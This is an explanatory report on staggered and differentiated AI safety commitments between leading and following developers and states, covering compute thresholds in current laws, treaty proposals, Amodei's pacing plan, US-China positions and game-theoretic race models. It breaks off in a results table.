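# Staggered safety commitments for leading and following AI developers, and whether they reduce defection

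## Leaders, followers and the ways to defect from a safety agreement

A safety agreement among AI developers is a set of promises about how they will train, test and release their systems. The governments that host the developers can also make such an agreement. Its duties may begin on the same day for every party, or at different times for different parties, which makes it a staggered commitment. Staggering is attractive because a party that would refuse a duty today may accept the same duty for next year, though it may not keep its word when the duty begins.

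Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and someone proposes that both hold every new model back for three months of testing before release. The leader agrees, and the follower says it will sign too if its own obligation starts a year later. During that year, customers get the leader's models three months late and the follower's on time, so the leader's six-month advantage in the market shrinks to three. When the year ends, the follower has to start holding its own models back or find a reason not to.

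Safety work takes time, which the leader and follower are competing for. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial" because American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Safety work also takes computing capacity. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a developer as dividing its computing capacity among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, and a chip doing one of these tasks cannot do the others.

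How far a careful developer falls behind depends on what its safety commitment restricts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes withholding finished models from pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. A developer that only delays release can keep improving its models in private. The delay may also slow its rivals, because followers "draft", using the leader's outputs, methods and published results to advance with less work, and they cannot draft off a model that nobody outside has seen. ChinaTalk reasons that if drafting saves a follower six months and the leader holds its models for six months longer, the gap between them may barely change. Amodei's account of a release delay suggests a larger loss. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and he later wrote that this probably gave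 up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", a remark that Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes with some scepticism. Both claims can be true, because a rival that does its own research loses little when the leader withholds a model and gains the full length of the delay in the market.

### Who leads, and over whom

The leader is the developer with the most capable AI systems at a given time, or the state that hosts that developer. A follower is a developer or state that is behind the leader but could catch up. The lead is the gap between them, measured in months of progress at the normal pace.

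A leader with a six-month lead may be able to halt for more than six months and still be ahead, because much of a follower's progress may come from the leader's work, and the follower has less of that work to draw on as the gap closes. Gan therefore distinguishes the lead from the catch-up time, which is the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead. In his worked example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a halted leader. These figures come from a scenario, and nobody has measured them. If they held in the opening case, a leader that halted altogether, instead of only testing, would lose its lead at about the time its rival's duty began.

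A "leader" can be a company or a country, and the two differ in how long they can delay without losing their lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes steps at three levels: a single company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access; companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress; and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says the lead over China limits any slowdown at the second level, because a longer one would let unpaced Chinese projects pull ahead. A company that slowed down alone would lose its lead long before its country did, because its nearest rival is probably in the same country and only a few months behind. A law that binds all domestic developers removes the risk of falling behind a domestic rival, but not the risk of falling behind a foreign one.

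It also gives domestic followers a grievance. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the limits for everybody. Cohere is on the democratic side of the race between countries, but it trails the leading labs in the race between companies.

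### Four ways to make a duty unequal

A staggered commitment is one kind of differentiated commitment, which is any commitment whose content differs between the parties. The difference can lie in four places:

- The start date. The leader tests its new models for three months from this January, the follower from next January. The time in between is the grace period, during which one party already carries the duty and another does not yet.
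- The strictness. Both begin this January, but the leader tests for three months and the follower for one.
- The trigger. The duty attaches to any developer that passes a stated size or capability. Amodei wants his proposed American law to cover only companies at the frontier and to spare smaller ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.
- The support. Both test for three months, and the leader lends the follower its test suites or pays for the evaluators.

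Support differs from the other options because it makes a duty easier to meet without reducing it. Gan's example gives some theoretical reason to want it. A mutual pause can be sustained for 18.9 months, or for 25.5 months if the follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research, because cooperation is then worth more to both and a secret breakout is less tempting. Help from the leader is one way to bring a weaker party up to that level, but leaders are reluctant to give it. A policy paper by Anthropic on the state of the race in 2028 describes the main task of the United States and its allies as "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up" (the Chinese Communist Party). Sharing a test suite for biological weapons risk gives away little, but sharing methods for monitoring or training a model might give away more, and the parties would have to agree on where to draw the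 line between these kinds of help.

AI companies have already used triggers. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a primer on what it calls if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay deployment or development until it does. The capability that triggers the duty is called the tripwire. The primer's example is the ability to advise a malicious actor so well that he would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do that, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing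 when the warning signs appear. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published policies of roughly this form by mid-2024.

Commitments that require safeguards only once a dangerous capability appears appeal to people who disagree about when, or whether, that will happen. Someone who expects the capability next year would expect safeguards by then, while a person who thinks it will never appear has agreed to little more than some testing.

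An if-then rule that is worded the same for everyone still has a staggered effect, because the leader reaches the tripwire first. In the opening case, the follower would get a grace period of about six months without negotiating for it, or less if it used the leader's work to catch up. It also could not simply wait for a date, because its duty would begin when it reached the capability that makes the duty necessary. The weak point is measurement. A model may seem to lack a capability because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, so a developer that grades its own tests can postpone its duty by testing half-heartedly. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests a buffer, with safeguards due when tests show that the tripwire is near. This helps more against honest error than against a developer that would rather not know what its model can do.

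### Who should go first

With a start date, unlike a tripwire, the parties have to choose the order.

Followers have reason to want the leader bound first, because it gives them time to close the gap. People worried mainly about accidents may want the same order because the leader has the most capable systems, whose failure would do the most harm. The leader may be willing to go first, within limits. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company in front can pull the others towards better practice, because recruits and customers start to ask rivals for whatever the leader does. He admits that being in front gives the example more force but also speeds up the whole field.

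Leaders also have an obvious reason to prefer that followers go first. If the follower slows down while the leader does not, the lead grows, and the leader can then more safely take on a duty of its own. This preference need not be purely selfish. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush their models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable ones internal for months, and it is reasonable to want the more hurried developers restrained first. But if the leader's duty starts only when its lead is large enough, and no number is set, it may never start. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down. Nobody gave her a clear answer, and she concludes from the policies in force that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

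*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites experts who see American advocates and opponents of a slowdown as sharing the aim of containing China. State media have their own reasons to print that view, but Amodei does tie coordination with China to "holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad. A follower asked to sign first under those conditions would have to trust the leader a good deal.

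### Leaving, cheating and staying out

Defection means breaking a duty that one has accepted, openly or in secret, or leaving the agreement to escape it. The simplest kind is open exit, in which a party announces its withdrawal, waits out any notice period the text requires, and leaves. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed treaties on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer and found none that specified when the whole treaty should end. They deal mainly with how a single state may leave. For AI, he recommends four months' notice because an outsider might suddenly acquire enough chips to rival the signatories, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A signatory would need to be free of the agreement by then. Short notice protects a party that wants to leave, but the remaining parties would prefer a longer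 period.

A party can cheat in secret while the agreement stays in force. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) mentions that countries might sign and then continue the work in classified programmes or through private companies. This is worse than exit because the other side takes longer to respond. It has to detect the cheating, decide that it matters and restart its own work, all within the catch-up time. Gan shows that a response fast enough in the first month of a pause can be too slow a year later, because computing capacity keeps growing and a cheat can do more with it.

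A free-rider stays outside the agreement and accepts no limits itself, but benefits from the members' restraint, which makes the world safer and slows the leader. Because it has broken no promise, it is not strictly a defector, and penalties for breaking promises do not apply to it.

One form of defection is possible only under a staggered agreement. A follower joins, benefits from the grace period while the leader alone is bound, and leaves just before its own duty starts. If the text allows withdrawal, the follower has broken no rule, even though it has been free-riding for a year, perhaps with the leader's support. It may also have used that time to prepare. Finke warns that under agreements with a fixed end date, developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the remaining time getting ready to speed up. A grace period offers the same opportunity to a follower that does not mean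 to stay.

### Joining is one decision, keeping the duty another

A party will join a safety agreement only if joining is worth more to it than staying out (the participation condition). Once a duty applies, the party will keep it only if keeping it is worth more than breaking it (the compliance condition). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related point about compliance, that the careful party has the advantage where violating an agreement leaves a party worse off than satisfying it.

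An agreement can pass the compliance test but still be unacceptable to the parties. Inspectors in every data centre might deter all cheating but cost so much that neither side would sign. When Gan doubles the cost of monitoring in his example, no level of inspection is both strict enough to deter a breakout and cheap enough for the parties to accept. Gan acknowledges that the payoffs behind this result are assumptions, but the conflict between deterrence and cost does not depend on their exact values.

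The opening case has the opposite weakness. The follower has no duties for a year, so it gives up almost nothing by joining, and the participation condition is easy to meet. But the grace period alone doesn't help meet the compliance condition, which the follower first faces in month thirteen, when it has already received the benefit and only the burden is left. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building limits into AI chips, proposes judging an agreement's stability by how much the first party to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. By that standard, the grace period may make the agreement less stable. In Gan's calibration, a follower that used the year to match the leader's computing capacity would catch a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of twelve, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

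Two things could make the follower more likely to comply. By month thirteen the leader has a year's experience of testing, which could make the follower's duty easier to carry out, and the follower may have become more afraid of its own systems as they grew more powerful. The leader might also defect, and earlier than the follower. It has to keep its promise throughout the grace period while its lead shrinks, and all it has received in return is the follower's promise to comply the next year.

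## How AI laws and treaty proposals divide duties between leaders and followers

The AI laws now in force impose duties on a developer once its models or revenue exceed a set size, and do not name leaders or followers. Like an if-then commitment, such a law normally binds the leader first. Most treaty proposals set one limit for every state from the same day, so they need some other way to get followers to sign.

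### Thresholds of computing and revenue

The usual measure of size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, explain that this measure is popular because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can count them. They treat a compute threshold as a first filter for models that may be dangerous, though it cannot show that a particular model is dangerous.

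The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A follower takes on these duties when it trains a model with that much compute, however long after the leader. It could try to avoid them by staying just below the threshold, but the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or reach are comparable.

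The Act also staggers duties by date. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market into line. The extension helps any company that released models before the duties began, including the leaders, rather than followers specifically. A newcomer that released its first model in September 2025 had duties from the start. Leaders probably gain little from the extra two years, because they replace their models often and each replacement must comply immediately, while a slower company that keeps selling an old model gains more.

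California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses two thresholds. A developer that has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, ten times the European figure, must publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, defines large developers by the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

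Revenue is a poor measure of which developer is ahead. A well-funded laboratory with a very capable model and few customers could lead the field yet have only California's lighter duties. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for federal rules, would close that gap. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

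Few companies would turn customers away to avoid publishing a framework, so the revenue threshold probably gives followers little reason to stay small. The compute threshold is easier to stay under. Scholefield and colleagues note that better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires. A follower a year behind can therefore use fewer operations to reach the capability that brought the leader under the law, and fewer still if it trains on the leader's outputs. A follower that stays under the threshold this way is a free-rider, and its model may be just as dangerous as the leader's. The review cites Heim and Koessler, who would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months. The direction of these revisions matters as much as their frequency, because lowering the threshold as algorithms improve brings followers under the law sooner, while raising it to keep pace with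 the largest models exempts them.

Congress may replace the state thresholds. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta) reports that Amodei would prefer a federal minimum that states may exceed. A growing follower might cross several thresholds at different times under his version, but would probably face only the federal one under the Senate draft.

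### One limit for every state

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is the plainest example of the uniform design. It accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. To leave a wide safety margin, it would also ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any run above 10²³ FLOP that further trains a finished model. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency beforehand, and could go ahead if the agency did not respond within thirty days. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every state would have to register each cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and move it to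 a monitored site. The drafters describe the treaty's numbers as guesses.

None of this distinguishes the United States from China, or either from a country with no AI industry. This is because the drafters compare a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, a year's grace period is a year in which a follower might build a superintelligence. The drafters acknowledge that governments may prefer smaller steps that keep a later halt possible, but advise against such steps because they think the situation is already out of control.

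A uniform limit can still have unequal effects. The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the European threshold, and the leading developers passed that level years ago. The draft restricts new training but does not require developers to delete existing models. A follower that had not trained a comparable model before the treaty began could no longer do so, so the leader would stop improving but remain ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar halt, under a coalition led by the United States and China, and would also preserve access to current AI applications. This would benefit users, but it would also favor the leader, which has the best current models. A staggered agreement would at least give the follower time to narrow the gap.

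In return, the draft treaty offers China, the main follower, equal standing with the United States. Each would hold one of fifteen seats on the agency's executive council, where most decisions need a simple majority and no member has a veto. Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. That presumption would not cover chipmaking equipment, where approval would depend on how likely the buyer seemed to divert the equipment or leave the treaty. A country that other members distrusted might therefore be unable to build up its own chip industry even after signing.

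Staying out would be much worse. Members would block AI chip sales to outsiders by default, and as a last resort could sabotage or attack an outsider's AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The draft meets the participation condition mostly by penalizing states that stay out. On paper, this leaves almost no room for free-riding, although it is hard to be confident that members would carry out such threats against a nuclear power.

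The exit clause addresses the risk that a follower joins, benefits from the leader's restraint and then leaves. A departing state must give twelve months' notice, compared with the four months Finke recommends, and during that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A state that complied would leave with less than it had when it joined, but one determined to race would more likely expel the inspectors, and the other members would again have to rely on sanctions and force.

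Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which also sets a single compute threshold for everyone, but crossing it leads to oversight instead of a ban. Government testing bodies, usually called AI safety institutes, would examine a model's inner workings at intervals during its development, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the host state would have to make the developer pause. The leader would normally face the auditors first and be the first to pause if its model turned out to be dangerous.

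The proposal leaves the institutes to set the compute threshold, which would determine how long a follower's grace period lasted. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review suggest thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, generally lower than those in the laws. At the bottom of that range, practically every serious developer would already be above the threshold, so duties would no longer be staggered. One of the reviewed proposals, by Tolga Bilge, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP, so there would be no leaders or followers beyond that point. Scholefield and colleagues make no exception for such a laboratory.

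Some researchers think that sharing the benefits of AI and giving members favourable terms of trade are the most promising ways to attract signatories. In a scheme by Robert Trager and others, an international body would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A follower that stayed out would lose customers. Trade has an advantage over a gift at signing, because members can withdraw it later. If a state lost its certification when it broke the rules, the incentive to join would also be a reason to comply after joining. This would work only if the other members were willing to lose the trade as well.

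### Access to AI in return for limits

Stauffacher (2026) makes the exchange between restraint and support explicit in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper he prepared for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace with the help of Anthropic's Claude. He models his proposal on banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on stricter common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left the rest of banking regulation to each country. Stauffacher wants binding international rules only for the largest AI systems, and only against loss of control and biological, cyber or military misuse. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing and incident reports, and national governments would handle everything else.

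The binding rules would cover systems that exceed a training compute threshold, which negotiators would set between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and that have "demonstrated capability well beyond the prior state of the art". Stauffacher argues that rivals can agree on such rules because they depend on what a system can do, not who built it. The comparison with the prior state of the art weakens this argument somewhat. If regulators compared each new system with the best existing one, a follower that only matched the leader would never be covered, however dangerous its system was. To cover followers at all, regulators would have to compare systems with the state of the art on a set date or use a fixed list of capabilities.

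In return, countries without frontier AI would get help adapting open models to their own languages and needs, shared regional computing centres, and public money for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. Stauffacher compares this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired limits on weapons with a promise to share peaceful technology. Much of the Global South believes the nuclear powers shared too little of it, so he wants access to AI to be "real, funded, and early".

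This could bring in many countries, but few of them are followers that could catch up. A state that will never train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP gives up nothing by promising not to do it unsafely. China, however, is listed by Stauffacher among the few places that already have the energy, chips, data, talent and capital for frontier models. It also releases several of its leading models openly, so it supplies access more than it receives it. The bargain therefore offers the least to China, the follower whose defection would matter most.

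The form of support also affects how well it deters cheating. The operators of a shared computing centre can close a country's account the day it breaks the rules, but nobody can take back an open model that the country has already downloaded.

### Amodei's plan and the lead it depends on

Amodei's plan of September 2026 has the leading side go first at every stage. Of the three steps described earlier, Anthropic committed only to the first, embedded evaluators, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order. But coordination among companies in democracies needs government support, because some forms of it are legally difficult for competitors. He wants coordination with authoritarian states only "to the extent this is possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes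 him as saying that companies can set standards together voluntarily in the meantime.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development with little setup time, although preparation would make this cheaper and more effective.

In effect, China would get a grace period of unknown length without agreeing to take on any duties when it ends. It could not defect from the first two steps, since it would have made no promise. Until the third step, only the American companies and their allies could defect.

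TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that a key part of pacing is to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", because that lead limits how far democracies can slow down. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists the measures he wants to maintain that lead: blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, ending remote access from China to data centres, protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets, and acting against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. These measures make it safer for the leader to adopt safety commitments first, and so reduce its temptation to abandon them partway. They also remove the follower's chance to catch up, which is a large part of a grace period's appeal. Amodei raises the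 possibility of a global pause, but TechRadar reports that he thinks agreement on one is unlikely.

In November, Amodei outlined five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier. According to InfoCom, the risk assessments would cover a company's internal training and use of models as well as their release, and public agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the tests. Under the pacing principle, the government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Amodei thinks voluntary promises are not enough, because a single company that breaks them can put the public at risk.

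The speed limit is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build a better one. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, with an exemption for safety research.

Suppose an American company finishes two frontier models a year. Under this rule, it could not use its newest model to build successors for four to six months of that year. If the wait shortened a six-month lead over China by that full amount, the lead would be gone in twelve to eighteen months. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers and older models keep working during the wait. But the loss would recur with every model, whereas holding back a single release would shorten the lead only once. The loss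 would also grow as AI did more of the research, since going without its best model would then slow the company more.

Among American companies, the effect depends on which models have to wait. Anthropic's rule applies to newly trained models that advance the frontier. If the law copied it, a follower whose model only equalled the leader's could use it immediately to develop its next model, while the leader would have to wait 60 or 90 days after each advance. This would narrow the gap between the companies until one of them overtook the leader and had to wait instead. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of capability would avoid this and still exempt companies that are far behind.

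### Objections from Beijing, Washington and smaller companies

China objects mainly to the order that the plan would preserve. The state newspaper *China Daily* called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes *Global Times* accusing the United States of trying to keep its "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Trivium's head of technology research, Kendra Schaefer, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Amodei's tone has not helped either. In a letter in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger".

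*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) gives a further reason for China to refuse. American companies think AI may soon improve itself fast enough to escape human control. Chinese companies, which have less computing power and progress more slowly, believe that moment is still a long way off, and Chinese policymakers seem to agree. The companies see no crisis that would justify slowing down, and they are trying to move faster to close the gap. They must still register most new public-facing models with the government and get them through a series of tests before release, but the rules mainly address political content, fraud, dependence on chatbots and child safety.

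If Chan is right, China is less likely to accept a start date a year away than a trigger tied to AI self-improvement, which it expects to come late. China would still have to trust whoever decided that the trigger had been reached.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. In his subtitle, he proposes trading throttling for pacing, which would let the leader lift restrictions on China in return for a commitment. Amodei would keep export controls even while negotiating, which gives a follower much less reason to sign.

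President Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. InfoCom reports that he has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for milder rules, and has warned that strict ones could slow American progress. Alberto reports that he answered the proposed slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei treats the lead as time that the United States can partly use for safety. If losing any of the lead could decide the contest, none of that time would be available for safety, and no arrangement in which the leader goes first would be acceptable. In Qian's conversations in Washington, nobody would say how large a lead was enough, which suggests that others share Trump's view.

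Smaller companies fear that the leaders will write the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, said that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers let incumbents "close the club behind them", Freedom Bunker reports. His complaint resembles Aidan Gomez's objection to Amodei's plan. It is weakest for a small company, which would have no duties while it stayed below the thresholds. It is stronger for a company about to cross them, because an audit would take a larger share of its revenue than of Anthropic's or Google's.

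There is also some evidence that leaders help write the rules. Politico obtained a confidential Anthropic draft for Congress that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A threshold that high would keep a small rival's ordinary product from being blocked, but it would also protect most of Anthropic's products.

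Other critics think all of these plans require too little of the leader. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a ban on AI that humans cannot control, and that he has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Under a permanent ban, no developer's duties would begin later than another's, although a single country's ban would bind only the companies within its reach.

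### What the United States and China have agreed

Before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing, define their most urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Both governments had already rejected Amodei's call for pacing. The visit led to plans for a dialogue on AI, which Trivium expected to begin in November. A few days later, Trivium host Andrew Polk said it was unclear exactly what this meant. Amodei's November essay also credits the White House with steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

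Neither the hotline nor the regular talks, as described, limits what the United States or China may train, requires tests before release or sets a date for such duties to start. The two governments have not yet had to decide who should go first. A hotline could still help in a crisis, and regular talks might eventually produce a list of dangers that both sides recognise.

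## Race models: how the size of the lead changes the temptation to defect

A race model is a simplified competition used to work out what each competitor would do if it cared only about its own payoff. Researchers choose the players, their options, and each player's payoff from every combination of options. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player could improve on by changing its own choice alone. An agreement needs little enforcement if everyone keeping it is an equilibrium; otherwise, at least one player will want to break it. Because the payoffs are mostly guesses, these models show the direction of a change's effect more reliably than its size. None of the models below includes a grace period, so their implications for staggered duties are inferences.

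Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe about the simplest case. Two companies each either cooperate, by investing enough in safety, or defect, by cutting that investment to go faster. Call a company's payoff *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

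*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

Companies are therefore more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, gain more from joint restraint, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by cheating a careful rival, or fear joint defection more.

Under a leader-first agreement, the follower can watch the leader for a year before its own duty begins. By month thirteen, its confidence that the leader will cooperate (*p*) should be high, and its choice depends on whether keeping its word (*a*) is worth more than cheating a partner that keeps its own (*c*). The leader has no such reassurance during the grace period, when it cooperates alone and receives the payoff for doing so (*b*).

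Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation is harder between close competitors, because a company that is nearly level gains more from cheating and expects its rival to see the same opportunity. They cite research on races without a finishing line, in which a wide gap gives the leader less reason to trade safety for speed. A grace period that lets the follower catch up would then raise the reward for cheating just as the follower's commitments take effect. But their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Late entrants can often build on the pioneer's work and learn from its market, and if that makes second place nearly as good as first, companies have less reason to race.

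### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes the size of the lead in a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

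Suppose that every team knows every capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ to catch up. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the second team, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity. The second team is content to lose as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, or equivalently, *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is larger than the enmity.

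At full enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.5 runs a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and one with a lead of 0.25 runs a 75 per cent risk. Halving the enmity lowers the second leader's risk to 50 per cent. If a grace period cuts a lead from six months to three, as in the opening case, the level of safety the leader can sustain afterwards also halves, unless half the original lead is still enough for full safety.

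The risk also depends on the number of teams, what they know, and µ, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. The table gives the probability of disaster at full enmity, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| What teams know | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 4 | 5 teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
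| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

The danger falls as capability matters more, because skipping precautions then helps a team less. When capability hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability, enmity is moderate and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

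Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners. When enmity and µ are both low, however, full public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to each other's moves, so they cannot make promises that depend on what others do. This is a serious omission for studying agreements. The payoffs are also an odd way to represent a catastrophe, since a team with full enmity is indifferent between a rival's success and a disaster that destroys everything.

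### When the leader pauses and the follower sprints

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. Their paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review. It comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, so they have an interest in finding that a moratorium can work. The players are two states, a leader and a follower, and four parameters describe their situation:

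- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and resources.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing a safe race costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is the harm to both sides if the winner loses control, measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty measures how far the more capable side can still lose because nobody knows what building superintelligence takes.

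Each state either pauses, which means full safety, or races. Racing gives a state a boost of 0.15 on the scale of the capability gap, but if a state that races wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this chance of catastrophe on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more.

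There are four possible outcomes. Both developers pause in "Safe Harmony", and both race in "Preemption". In "Trust", both would prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races. The table shows the costs of catastrophe at which each outcome occurs in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1), calculated from the formulas in the preprint's appendix.

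| Capability gap | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | never | below 3.9 | never | above 3.9 |

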